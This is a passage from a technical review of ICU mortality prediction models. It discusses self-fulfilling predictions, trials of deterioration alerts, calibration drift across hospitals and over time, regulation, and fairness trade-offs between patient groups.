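The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that net benefit treats B as known, but nobody has measured how much patients gain when a notes model prompts a review. If a review changes nothing for the patients who are going to die, B is 0, the threshold is 100%, and no alert is worth raising, even from a perfectly calibrated model. Vickers and colleagues accept that practice may be messier than their method assumes, and suggest that in some cases researchers should also study how a model affects doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes.

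## The case for requiring proof of benefit, and what clinicians need

AUROC and calibration measure how well a model predicted deaths among patients treated before it was in use. Once staff can see the predictions, they may treat patients differently, and different patients may die. People who hold the third view therefore ask whether patients fare better, or at least receive better care, when staff have the score. Courtright, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who tested a mortality model on hospital wards, said in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics*, "Predictive models on their own do not improve care."

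### Predictions that make themselves come true

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer center that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, which excludes those with fast-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the excluded patients are the ones who gained most from treatment. They now die sooner, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUROC still looks good.

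The same can happen to the 1,000 patients in the earlier examples. With full treatment, 60 of the 100 patients in model A's top band die. Suppose doctors take the 60% risk to mean that treatment is futile and withdraw it from all 100, and 90 of them die.

| Measure | Full treatment | Treatment withdrawn from the top band | Same, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 1,000 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
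| Predicted risk in the top band | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Death rate in the top band | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Brier score | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Although thirty more patients die, AUROC and the Brier score both improve because outcomes in the top risk band are now easier to predict. Net benefit at a 15% threshold also rises, from 0.053 to 0.088, because the formula counts every flagged death as a success.

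Calibration is the only sign of a problem, because the model predicted 100 deaths and 130 occurred. Recalibrating, the routine response, would raise the predicted risk in the top band to 90%. That figure is accurate for patients from whom doctors withdraw treatment. But the next family would be told the risk is 90% even if the patient would have a 40% chance of surviving with treatment, and doctors would have even more reason to stop treating.

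A model that helps patients can appear to perform worse as a result. Suppose instead that staff review everyone in the top band and prevent 20 of the 60 deaths. AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.822, and the model now overestimates the band's risk by 20 percentage points. A hospital that monitors only AUROC might switch the model off. Recalibrating the band to 40% could also harm patients. If the alert threshold were 50%, staff would stop doing the reviews that were preventing deaths.

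Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a rise in AUROC indicates harm. They used a deliberately simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, either everyone or nobody received the treatment before the model was introduced, and staff with the model treat only one of the two groups. The table restates their results for a model that predicts death.

| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
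|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The ICU example of withdrawn treatment belongs in the last row. If a treatment helps every patient and staff give it only to those with the better outlook, AUROC never falls, however well the model ranked patients before. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, AUROC rose by more than 0.1 for some harmful models.

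The table is only a rough guide for a real ICU, where doctors rarely treat everyone or nobody, and where changes in the patients or the records also affect AUROC. The mechanism is still plausible there, since ICU staff do stop life support when they expect a patient to die.

A second result complicates the case for putting correct probabilities first. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing useful. If staff treat a group differently because of its predicted risk, and the treatment affects survival, the group's death rate moves away from the prediction. If the prediction is still right, either staff did not change the group's treatment or the change did not affect its death rate.

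However, the proof measures usefulness only by the predicted outcome. A prediction might prompt a doctor to ask dying patients what they want. That can improve care without changing whether the patients die, and the model would stay calibrated.

### Trials of warning systems

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of benefit to be a cluster-randomized trial, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, can see the model's predictions and others cannot. Most trials so far have tested early warning systems, mainly on general wards. These systems predict deterioration, usually defined as cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to the ICU, or death. The trials are therefore indirect evidence about a model that predicts death from ICU notes.

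Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system closest to a note-based mortality model. CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' structured entries and narrative notes to predict deterioration within 24 hours, because nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and record more, sometimes before the vital signs change. Staff see the prediction as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list, updated every hour.

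The CONCERN trial randomized 74 units in four hospitals, 21 of them ICUs, and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The hazard ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Unplanned transfers to the ICU rose by 25% with CONCERN, which may be part of how the system helped.

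This is the best evidence that software drawing on nurses' notes can save lives, but it has two limitations. The trial excluded patients in palliative care and those with orders not to resuscitate or intubate, so its death rate was far below the 10% or so typical of ICU studies. It also appears to have counted a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event, which would leave out patients who died in the ICU after an unexpected transfer there. The CONCERN group had more of those transfers, so the counting rule may explain some of the difference in mortality.

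CONCERN shows staff one of three colors rather than a probability. Its success supports the view that ranking patients well and getting the right people to look at them can be enough, at least for an alert.

Accurate alerts do not always improve outcomes. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomized trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients on the general wards of one US hospital. The alerts were highly specific for ICU transfer and death, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time did not change the rate of either. Another randomized ward trial tested a display that combined heart and breathing signals with other data. The display did not improve outcomes either, but clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, which weakened the comparison.

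*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a more encouraging trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read electrocardiograms and warned the physicians about patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome.

### Studies without randomization

Hospitals adopt these systems faster than researchers can test them in randomized trials, so most of the evidence compares patients before and after a system was introduced. Chua, Azimirad and Chia (2025), in *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems*, found 18 studies of automated ward alerts, of which two were randomized trials and 15 were before-and-after comparisons. All had at least a moderate risk of bias. The pooled risk ratio for death in hospital was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.05, which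 is compatible with anything from a 38% lower risk of death to a 5% higher one.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a recent study of 11 hospitals in one US health system, which shows how hard such results are to interpret. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into a widely used records system that combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. It alerts a rapid-response team when a patient reaches the highest-risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

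Those two figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death. Adjusting for differences in patients' risk reduced this to 18%, and unmeasured changes could account for more of the fall. The hospitals had also trained staff and changed how teams received alerts. O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated an intervention built on the same index with a stronger design. It compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it, two groups that should be much alike except for the alert. The study covered 9,938 patients at one academic center. The alert lowered the risk of a rapid-response call, an ICU transfer or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage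 points. Strictly, this estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

In the 11 hospitals, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the researchers took this as the system working, whereas in the single-center study fewer calls counted as success. Both interpretations can be right, because a call may mean that staff caught a problem early or that they missed it until it was urgent. The number of calls or transfers therefore cannot replace the number of deaths as a measure of benefit.

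*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study from 2026, covers 164,761 admissions to three hospitals that introduced a model at different times. The model uses four vital signs. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. The staggered start helps separate the model's effect from a general improvement in care, which would also have appeared in hospitals that did not yet have the model.

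*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a 35% lower risk of death, but its groups depended on what staff did. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, the study compared the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. A patient who died an hour after the alert, before anyone arrived, would fall into the second group and make the first look better.

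*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, by Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, is the only study here that took place entirely in an ICU. Cardiac arrests fell slightly after a pediatric ICU introduced a risk display, but the fall was not statistically significant.

The studies suggest that warning systems help when an alert reaches someone with the duty and the means to act on it. The size of their effect on deaths is still uncertain. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that established scores usually reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 for mortality outside the ICU, but that reductions in deaths, arrests and ICU admissions were at best small and inconsistent. Apart from CONCERN, the systems above whose inputs are known use measurements and structured entries,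 not notes.

### The cost of asking for proof

Requiring a trial of every model would take many patients and a long time. Suppose a notes model could lower ICU mortality from 10% to 9%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 13,500 patients in each group, or 27,000 in all. A unit with 1,000 admissions a year would take 27 years to enroll them. Randomizing whole units raises the number because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. By the time a large trial ends, the hospital may have replaced the model.

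Supporters of the third view have a partial answer. A hospital system that plans to introduce a model anyway can run a stepped-wedge trial, which randomizes the order in which its units receive the model. Every unit eventually gets it, and researchers compare the early units with those still waiting. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the protocol for such a trial in Korea. The protocol's first author works for VUNO, a company with an interest in the result.

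The other answer is to measure something that changes more often than death, such as how soon a doctor sees the patient. This makes trials much smaller, but it leaves open whether the earlier visit helped the patient. It seems reasonable to require more proof for riskier uses. A daily list that guides a few extra reviews can do little harm, so good ranking and careful monitoring may be enough. A mortality estimate that could lead a family to stop life support needs much stronger evidence, and the ICU example shows that accuracy measured after deployment cannot provide it.

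### Predictions that prompt a conversation

Some hospitals use mortality predictions to decide which patients to talk to about the care they want. Testing this use avoids part of the sample-size problem, because the outcome is whether the conversation happens.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial of 20,506 patients in nine cancer clinics. A model flagged patients whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days was 10% or more. Clinicians received weekly emails comparing them with their peers, a list of upcoming high-risk patients, and a reminder text on the morning of each appointment. The model used structured records and no notes, according to *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations*, a review of such programs.

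| Outcome | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation at a high-risk patient's appointment | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation at any other appointment | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| ICU stay in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital, among those who died | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

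The first three differences were statistically significant after adjustment and the last three were not. Conversations roughly tripled even among patients whom the model had not flagged, so the emails and peer comparisons probably caused much of the increase. Their effect cannot be separated from that of the predictions in this trial, and patients were not asked whether the conversations helped them.

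Researchers have also used predictions to bring in palliative care specialists, who treat symptoms and help seriously ill patients plan their care. In the pilot study *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (2019), a predicted six-month risk of death of 30% or more triggered a consultation on the second day in hospital, unless the patient's doctors opted out. Consultations rose by 74% and came about a day and a half sooner, according to Health Data Management's *EHR mortality prediction model boosts palliative care consults*. The study compared results before and after the change on the wards of one hospital.

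A randomized trial at the Mayo Clinic used a tool that predicted the need for palliative care rather than death. Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* reports 44% more timely referrals and 25% fewer readmissions within 60 days. The 25% is a reduction in the odds of readmission, and the researchers treated that result as exploratory.

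The choice of target matters because a patient can be close to death with no unmet needs, or in great distress but likely to survive. Courtright acknowledged in a Penn Medicine news release about the pilot that prognosis is an imperfect measure of who needs palliative care. Using even a perfectly calibrated mortality model would therefore lead to some consultations for the wrong patients.

### What physicians can already predict

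A score is useful only if it adds to what the doctor knows. In 2006, Sinuff and colleagues pooled 12 studies that compared mortality predictions from ICU physicians and severity scores in the first 24 hours after admission. The physicians' AUROC was about 0.85 and the scores' was about 0.63. Both were only moderately accurate, and the result predates current models.

The notes model of Bakumenko and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.876, but it had 48 hours of data and different patients, so these figures can't show whether it would predict better than a doctor. Part of its performance may also come from doctors' prognoses for their patients, which can appear in the notes.

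A more useful test is whether a statistical model and a physician together predict better than either alone. SUPPORT, a large US study of seriously ill hospital patients in the 1990s, tested this for survival to six months. Its model had an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the physician's estimate raised it to 0.82.

The same project then ran a trial with 4,804 patients, in which doctors received the model's estimates and a trained nurse helped them talk with patients and families. Although the predictions were reasonably accurate, the program did not change when doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders, how many days patients spent in the ICU before death, or how much pain patients reported. This trial is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for the third view.

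### What clinicians need from the number

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ICU and emergency clinicians for a 2019 study. The clinicians wanted to see which of a patient's data a prediction was based on, so that they could compare it with their own judgment. They could accept a less accurate model if they knew where it fell short.

The first is a clearly defined event and time span. "Risk 30%" could mean death before discharge, death within six months, or a cardiac arrest tonight, and each calls for a different response. DIHI, the health-innovation institute at Duke University, describes a model that meets this requirement by predicting clinical deterioration within the next 12 hours. It covers patients on step-down units, which care for people too ill for an ordinary ward, and draws new data every 20 minutes.

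Clinicians also need to know what treatment a predicted risk is based on. Model A's 60% is the risk with full treatment, and reading it as the risk regardless of treatment would be a serious mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, or that estimate how much a treatment would change it. Such models are harder to build from past records because doctors chose who received each treatment, often for reasons that also affected survival.

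Accuracy matters most near the threshold for action, so a hospital that reviews every patient with a predicted risk of death above 15% should check how many patients with predictions between 10% and 20% die.

These checks should use the hospital's own patients. Duke tested its model on live data throughout 2024 before putting it into use in May 2025.

Clinicians should be able to check the reasons for a prediction against the chart. For a notes-based model, the software can highlight the sentences that raised the score. A doctor who sees a highlighted sentence about herniation can confirm that the scan shows one, or notice that the note was ruling it out. Highlighting does not prove that the model used the sentence the way a doctor would, so it is more useful for catching mistakes than for establishing trust.

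The software should also warn staff when a case is unusual, for instance when a patient has only one short note, a rare disease, or a record in a format that was not in the model's training data. Without a warning, a prediction based on one short note looks the same as a prediction based on two days of notes.

The number of alerts has to fit the staff available. Clinicians in the cancer trial saw a list of up to six high-risk patients a week. *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access* reports that in one trial fewer than half of the eligible patients received a consultation, largely because of a staff shortage. Lowering the alert threshold in that hospital would have lengthened the queue without helping more patients.

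Finally, someone has to be responsible for the model after it goes live, and that person should track deaths and treatment decisions as well as AUROC and calibration. In the example of withdrawn treatment, a monitor who looked only at AUROC would have reported an improvement. Counting the deaths in the top risk band, and the patients there who still received full treatment, would have exposed the problem.

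### What the law requires

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A bag-of-words model with a readable list of terms has a better case for meeting this condition than a transformer that outputs only a percentage. Software outside the exemption may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

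The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least its second-lowest risk class, and in the highest if a wrong decision could cause death. An independent body must assess the product, and the manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation, which need not include a randomized trial. The EU's AI Act will add duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and hospitals will have to assign competent people to oversee these systems. In late 2026 those duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

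Regulators also expect developers to monitor models after release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the FDA's guiding principles and a European Medicines Agency paper on AI in the development and use of medicines focus on whether predictions stay accurate. A hospital could follow that advice and still miss the 30 extra deaths.

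## Does calibration survive a new hospital, a new year or a different patient group?

Calibration often fails in a new hospital, a new year or a different patient group, even where the ranking of patients holds up well. This supports correcting the probabilities afterwards, as long as the ranking holds and the correction is simple and lasts. The longest record on both points comes from severity scores, which ICUs around the world have tested on their own patients for decades.

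### Severity scores in new countries and later years

SAPS 3 is the successor to SAPS II. Its developers used data that more than 300 ICUs worldwide had collected in 2002, and they supplied a general equation and adjusted ones for seven regions. Nassar, Malbouisson and Moreno (2014), in *Evaluation of simplified acute physiology score 3 performance*, reviewed 28 studies that applied the general equation to other ICU patients, 63,261 in all. The AUROC was at least 0.80 in 24 of them. Of the 25 that compared deaths with predictions, the equation overestimated mortality in 15 and underestimated it in six. Some of their results:

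| Setting | Patients | AUROC | Observed-to-expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 147 ICUs | 28,357 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Austria, 22 ICUs | 2,060 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| United States, 3 ICUs | 2,596 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Brazil, 3 ICUs | 5,780 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Brazil, 28 ICUs, cancer patients | 717 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| Brazil, 1 ICU, transplant patients | 501 | 0.70 | 1.94 |

The first and fourth rows have the same AUROC, but the equation predicted 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred in Italy and 2.2 times as many in the three Brazilian ICUs. The error also differs far more among the Brazilian rows than between Italy and Austria, so the kind of patient predicts the error better than the country does.

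That may be why the regional equations helped so little. Nineteen studies tried one, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test found no significant miscalibration in nine of them, but the general equation had already passed in six of those nine. Five studies fitted an equation to their own patients, and all five equations passed. This is good evidence for local correction but a weak test of whether the correction lasts, because each team evaluated its equation on patients from the same units.

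Calibration also worsens over time. In *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores*, Poncet, Perneger and colleagues (2017) applied both scores to 5,266 patients admitted to 120 European ICUs in 2011 and 2012. SAPS II, then about 20 years old, predicted that 30.1% would die, and 22.7% did. SAPS 3 predicted 25.4%. SAPS II was accurate to within 4 percentage points for patients with predicted risks up to 20%, but only about 50% of patients with a predicted risk of about 75% died.

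Poncet and colleagues also re-estimated the points for each item. AIDS fell from 17 points in SAPS II to 9, presumably because treatment had improved. The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.68 among patients with at least one of the items whose points had fallen, and 0.89 among the rest. Scaling down every prediction to correct the overall ratio of 0.75 would change these ratios to roughly 0.91 and 1.19, so the model would still overestimate risk in the first group and would now underestimate it in the second.

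The ICUs also differed from each other. To see how much of this was due to chance, Poncet and colleagues shuffled patients between ICUs 1,000 times and recalculated each unit's ratio. The real ratios varied more than the shuffled ones (p < 0.001), and hospital size and national health spending explained only part of the difference. A single correction for all of Europe would therefore leave many units with inaccurate risk estimates.

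Some severity scores predicted mortality well in new settings. *Validation of acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE) IV score* reports a predicted mortality of 25.6% against an actual 23.5% in 733 Korean patients, with an AUROC of 0.753. *Feasibility of transitioning from APACHE II to SAPS III as prognostic model* found both scores well calibrated in a Brazilian ICU. *The predictive performance of SAPS 2 and SAPS 3* shows that calibration can depend heavily on which score is used. In a German intermediate care unit where 30.2% of patients died, SAPS 3 predicted 29.9% and SAPS II predicted 17.4%.

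A calibration test must also use the outcome that the score predicts. Hernandez and Palo (2014), in *Performance of the SAPS 3 admission score*, compared SAPS 3, which predicts death in hospital, with deaths in the ICU among 2,426 patients in the Philippines. The score predicted 31.6% mortality, and 11.4% died in the ICU. Deaths on the ward after ICU discharge must account for part of that gap. The score still passed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is hardly possible with a gap that size unless the software had first refitted the predictions to the same patients.

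### A benchmark model moves from Boston to Stanford

Röösli and colleagues ran Harutyunyan and colleagues' benchmark model, a neural network trained on MIMIC-III, on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019. The model doesn't use notes, so the result concerns only structured data. They then retrained the same network on Stanford patients.

| Measure | Trained and tested in Boston | Trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | Retrained and tested at Stanford |
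|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Share of deaths flagged at a 50% cut-off | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Death rate | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 10.4% | 7.0% | Still too low |

At Stanford, the AUROC fell by 0.034. The AUPRC fell more, partly because Stanford's death rate is lower. Calibration worsened more than discrimination, with about 146 patients dying for every 100 deaths the model predicted.

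The direction of this error makes it hard to correct without local outcomes. About 13.5% of the model's training patients had died, compared with 10.2% at Stanford, so the base-rate formula would lower every prediction and bring the average from 7.0% to about 5%. The predictions needed to be raised instead, and only a count of Stanford's deaths could show that.

Differences in what the two hospitals recorded may explain some of the error. Stanford's data had no capillary refill rate, and about 15% of its stays had no score for the patient's verbal response, compared with 1% in Boston. The benchmark replaces missing values with normal ones, so a comatose patient with no recorded score would be given the verbal score of an awake patient.

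Retraining on Stanford data raised the AUROC above the original Boston figure, but the retrained model underestimated risk at every level, and its underestimates for high-risk patients were worse than the Boston model's. A team that retrains a neural network on local data therefore still has to check its probabilities and probably recalibrate them. The Stanford test set was small, and the confidence interval for the retrained model's AUROC was 0.839 to 0.904.

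### Differences between American hospitals

Two academic hospitals are a small sample. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) used 70,126 stays from 179 eICU hospitals. They took 1,631 stays from each of the ten largest hospitals, trained a logistic regression on the SAPS II inputs at one hospital and tested it at another, and repeated this for every pair.

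The median AUROC was 0.801, and half of all pairs fell between 0.778 and 0.832. The median calibration slope was 0.853, and the middle half fell between 0.725 and 0.983. Most of the transferred models had slopes below 1, which means their predicted risks were too extreme. Performance dropped most for a model trained at the hospital with the most stays, which also had an unusually low death rate. When this model was used at other hospitals, its AUROC typically fell by 0.087 and its slope by 0.312.

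Singh and colleagues then pooled the hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions. The median AUROC barely changed, at 0.804, but the median calibration slope rose to 0.968. Some of this improvement may come from less overfitting, because the regional models learned from about 5,000 stays each instead of 1,631. A slope close to 1 across a whole region can also hide hospitals above and below it, as it did in Europe. The study reports no calibration intercepts, so it does not show whether the average predicted risks were right.

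### External validations from 2026

Most recent tests still use the same few databases. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that fewer than half of studies of ICU sepsis models included external validation.

*Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* (Zhang, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of ranking and calibration diverging. The study moved a model based on age, sex, cancer type and blood tests from INSPIRE, a surgical database, to 8,456 admissions in MIMIC-IV. The patients had gastrointestinal cancer and were not an ICU group. Two other 2026 studies give enough detail to compare. *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for 180-day mortality* covers people with diabetes who had a heart attack, and *Association of early chloride-bicarbonate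 joint phenotypes with in-hospital mortality* tested a sepsis model from MIMIC-IV on 23,824 eICU stays.

| Model and outcome | AUROC where developed | AUROC elsewhere | Calibration slope elsewhere | Observed-to-expected deaths elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer procedures, death in hospital | 0.740 | 0.724 | 0.377 | 0.56 |
| Cancer procedures, death within a year | 0.815 | 0.676 | 0.287 | 1.79 |
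| Heart attack with diabetes, death within 180 days | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.527 | 0.65 |
| Sepsis, death in hospital | Not comparable | 0.789 | 0.846 | Not given |

In the first row the AUROC hardly changed, though the original figure is based on only 39 deaths. The slope of 0.377 and the intercept fitted with it (−2.016) relate the model's predicted risks to outcomes in MIMIC-IV. Patients with a predicted risk of 1% had an actual risk of about 2.3%, those at 10% had about 5.5%, and those at 50% had about 12%, so the model overestimated the risk of this last group about fourfold.

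Models using the same blood tests overestimated deaths in hospital and underestimated deaths within a year, so no rule of thumb about the new hospital's patients would have corrected both errors. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the one-year model on MIMIC-IV patients, which lowered its Brier score from 0.277 to 0.227. Predicting the base rate for everyone would have scored 0.247, so the model's probabilities went from worse than that baseline to slightly better. Its AUROC stayed near 0.68.

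Small details of the data mattered too. MIMIC-IV records C-reactive protein, one of the blood tests, in units that make the number ten times larger than in INSPIRE, so the team had to convert it. When they used only blood tests taken before the day of the procedure, the AUROC for death in hospital fell from 0.724 to 0.611.

Discrimination can also drop sharply at new hospitals. In *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on MIMIC-IV diagnosis codes, including codes from the current stay. The highest AUROC was 0.95 on held-out patients but 0.802 on eICU patients, where most calibration curves also moved away from the diagonal. Discrimination and calibration were both better on MIMIC-III, which comes from the same hospital as the training data, than on eICU.

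Teams tend to describe their models' calibration more favorably than their results justify. *Machine learning–based prognostic prediction and subphenotype identification in trauma-induced coagulopathy* reports good agreement in 260 outside patients, but the ECE was 0.119. *A simple nomogram for predicting in-hospital mortality in patients with sepsis-induced coagulopathy* calls its risk estimates precise, although the calibration error rose from 0.036 in the training patients to 0.088 in the validation set. Samples of this size produce some error by chance, so these figures don't support the descriptions but don't prove that either model is bad.

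*Prognostic value of platelet-to-white blood cell ratio in critically ill patients* found good calibration for patients with brain hemorrhages in both eICU and a separate hospital, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.763, though it shows the calibration only as curves. In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* (2025), a random forest tested on later patients kept an AUROC of 0.78 but was poorly calibrated.

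### What can change in the notes

All of these models use structured data. A heart rate of 120 means the same thing in Boston and at Stanford, but the words in a note depend on the writer, the software and local habit. A bag-of-words model shows how differences in wording affect the score. Suppose the invented model, with a constant of −2.2 and a coefficient of 1.0 for "unresponsive", counts how often each word occurs.

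If a hospital adds the line "Unresponsive: yes / no" to its note template and this raises every patient's predicted log-odds by 1.0, a typical predicted risk goes from 10% to 23%. The ranking of patients stays the same, and updating the model's intercept corrects the risks.

If staff start each note by pasting in the previous one and every word count doubles, a patient whose words added 1.0 to the log-odds goes from a predicted risk of 23% to 45%, and one whose words subtracted 1.0 goes from 4% to 1.5%. The calibration slope falls to 0.5, which logistic recalibration can fix but an intercept update cannot. Scaling all notes to the same length would cancel an even doubling. If only some staff copy text, the model also ranks patients less accurately, and no adjustment of the score will restore the ranking.

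If nurses at a second hospital write "unresp" and the model has no coefficient for that word, it can't distinguish their unresponsive patients from others and predicts risks that are too low for them. Other abbreviations change meaning between hospitals, such as "MS", which can be mental status or multiple sclerosis. Recalibration does not help here because the score no longer contains the information needed to tell these patients apart.

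American hospitals switched to ICD-10, a new edition of the diagnosis codes, in October 2015. The switch affects models that combine notes with codes, and it affects the notes themselves when the software inserts a coded problem list into them. Yan and colleagues converted the codes in their data to the older edition where they could and left the rest unchanged.

Some hospitals now use AI software that drafts notes from recorded conversations or from the chart. The notes in MIMIC-III end in 2012, so they include no such drafts. AI drafts are likely to be longer and more uniform than notes typed by residents, and the style of notes across a hospital could change on the day it adopts the software or the vendor updates it. Nobody can say in advance whether that would raise or lower a mortality model's predictions.

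Researchers have measured drift at the Boston hospital mostly in structured data. The AUROC of a network that predicts sepsis there fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over about a decade. For a mortality model, grouping raw measurements into expert-defined concepts limited the drop to 0.06. A similar approach might work for notes if software first converted "unresp" and "unresponsive" to the same concept, but the software would then have to handle new wording.

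Very few studies have tested a notes model's probabilities at a second hospital. In *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, Seinen, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022) found 126 studies, published up to March 2021, that predicted patients' outcomes from text. Only two included an external validation, so at most two can have checked calibration on external data. A third of the prediction problems used MIMIC data.

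There may well be no ICU mortality model that reads notes and has a published calibration check at another hospital. Mahbub and colleagues and Bakumenko and colleagues tested their notes models only on Boston patients, and Marafino and colleagues reported their cross-hospital results as AUROCs. *Development and external validation of a multimodal artificial intelligence mortality prediction model* (Mamandipoor, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads measurements, notes and chest X-rays. Its external tests used eICU and a Swiss database, neither of which contains notes, so they covered only the part of the model that reads structured data. That part's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and 0.89.

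The model of Mamandipoor and colleagues was not calibrated on its development data, MIMIC-III, either. The structured-data version had a Brier score of 0.19 there, worse than the 0.067 from predicting the 7.2% death rate for every patient. They oversampled deaths and also weighted them more heavily in the loss, and each step inflates the predicted risks.

### Calibration within patient groups

The benchmark model that Röösli and colleagues tested in Boston underestimated risk for patients on Medicare, public insurance mainly for people over 65, and slightly overestimated it for those on Medicaid, which covers people with very low incomes. At Stanford, the model underestimated risk more for women than for men.

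After retraining at Stanford, the model had better average calibration for Black patients than for any other ethnic group, but by far the worst discrimination. It underestimated risk for every group, and Black patients in the test set had the lowest death rate (7.3%), so its average prediction was closest to right for them. A hospital that checked fairness only by comparing average predicted and observed risks would have concluded that the model worked best for Black patients.

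Black patients accounted for only 354 of the 6,407 Stanford stays, with about 33 deaths, and the retrained model's test set included only some of those. But predictions were also worse for Black patients than for white patients in Boston, where Black patients had 2,016 stays, so chance is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

Singh and colleagues compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with everyone else. The calibration slopes of the two groups typically differed by 0.159 when a model moved between hospitals and by 0.104 when it moved between regions, so pooling helped less here than it had for the overall slope. Which group fared worse depended on the pair of hospitals. The true gaps are probably smaller than these figures, because the study uses absolute differences, which chance alone can push above zero, and one of the ten hospitals had just 74 patients in the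 smaller group.

Correcting each group separately is possible where there are enough deaths, but it does not make every measure of fairness equal. Röösli and colleagues describe three families of definitions: the model ignores attributes such as ethnicity, it makes errors at equal rates in each group, or its risks are correct within each group. The second and third usually conflict when groups have different death rates. For any group with death rate d,

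false positive rate = d / (1 − d) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall,

where the false positive rate is the share of survivors whom the model flags. If precision and recall are the same in two groups whose death rates differ, their false positive rates must differ.

In the two ICUs from the hospital comparison, for example, Model A is perfectly calibrated, and staff flag everyone with a risk above 15%.

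| Patients | Death rate | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier unit | 6.0% | 60% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Sicker unit | 16.9% | 60% | 71% | 9.6% |

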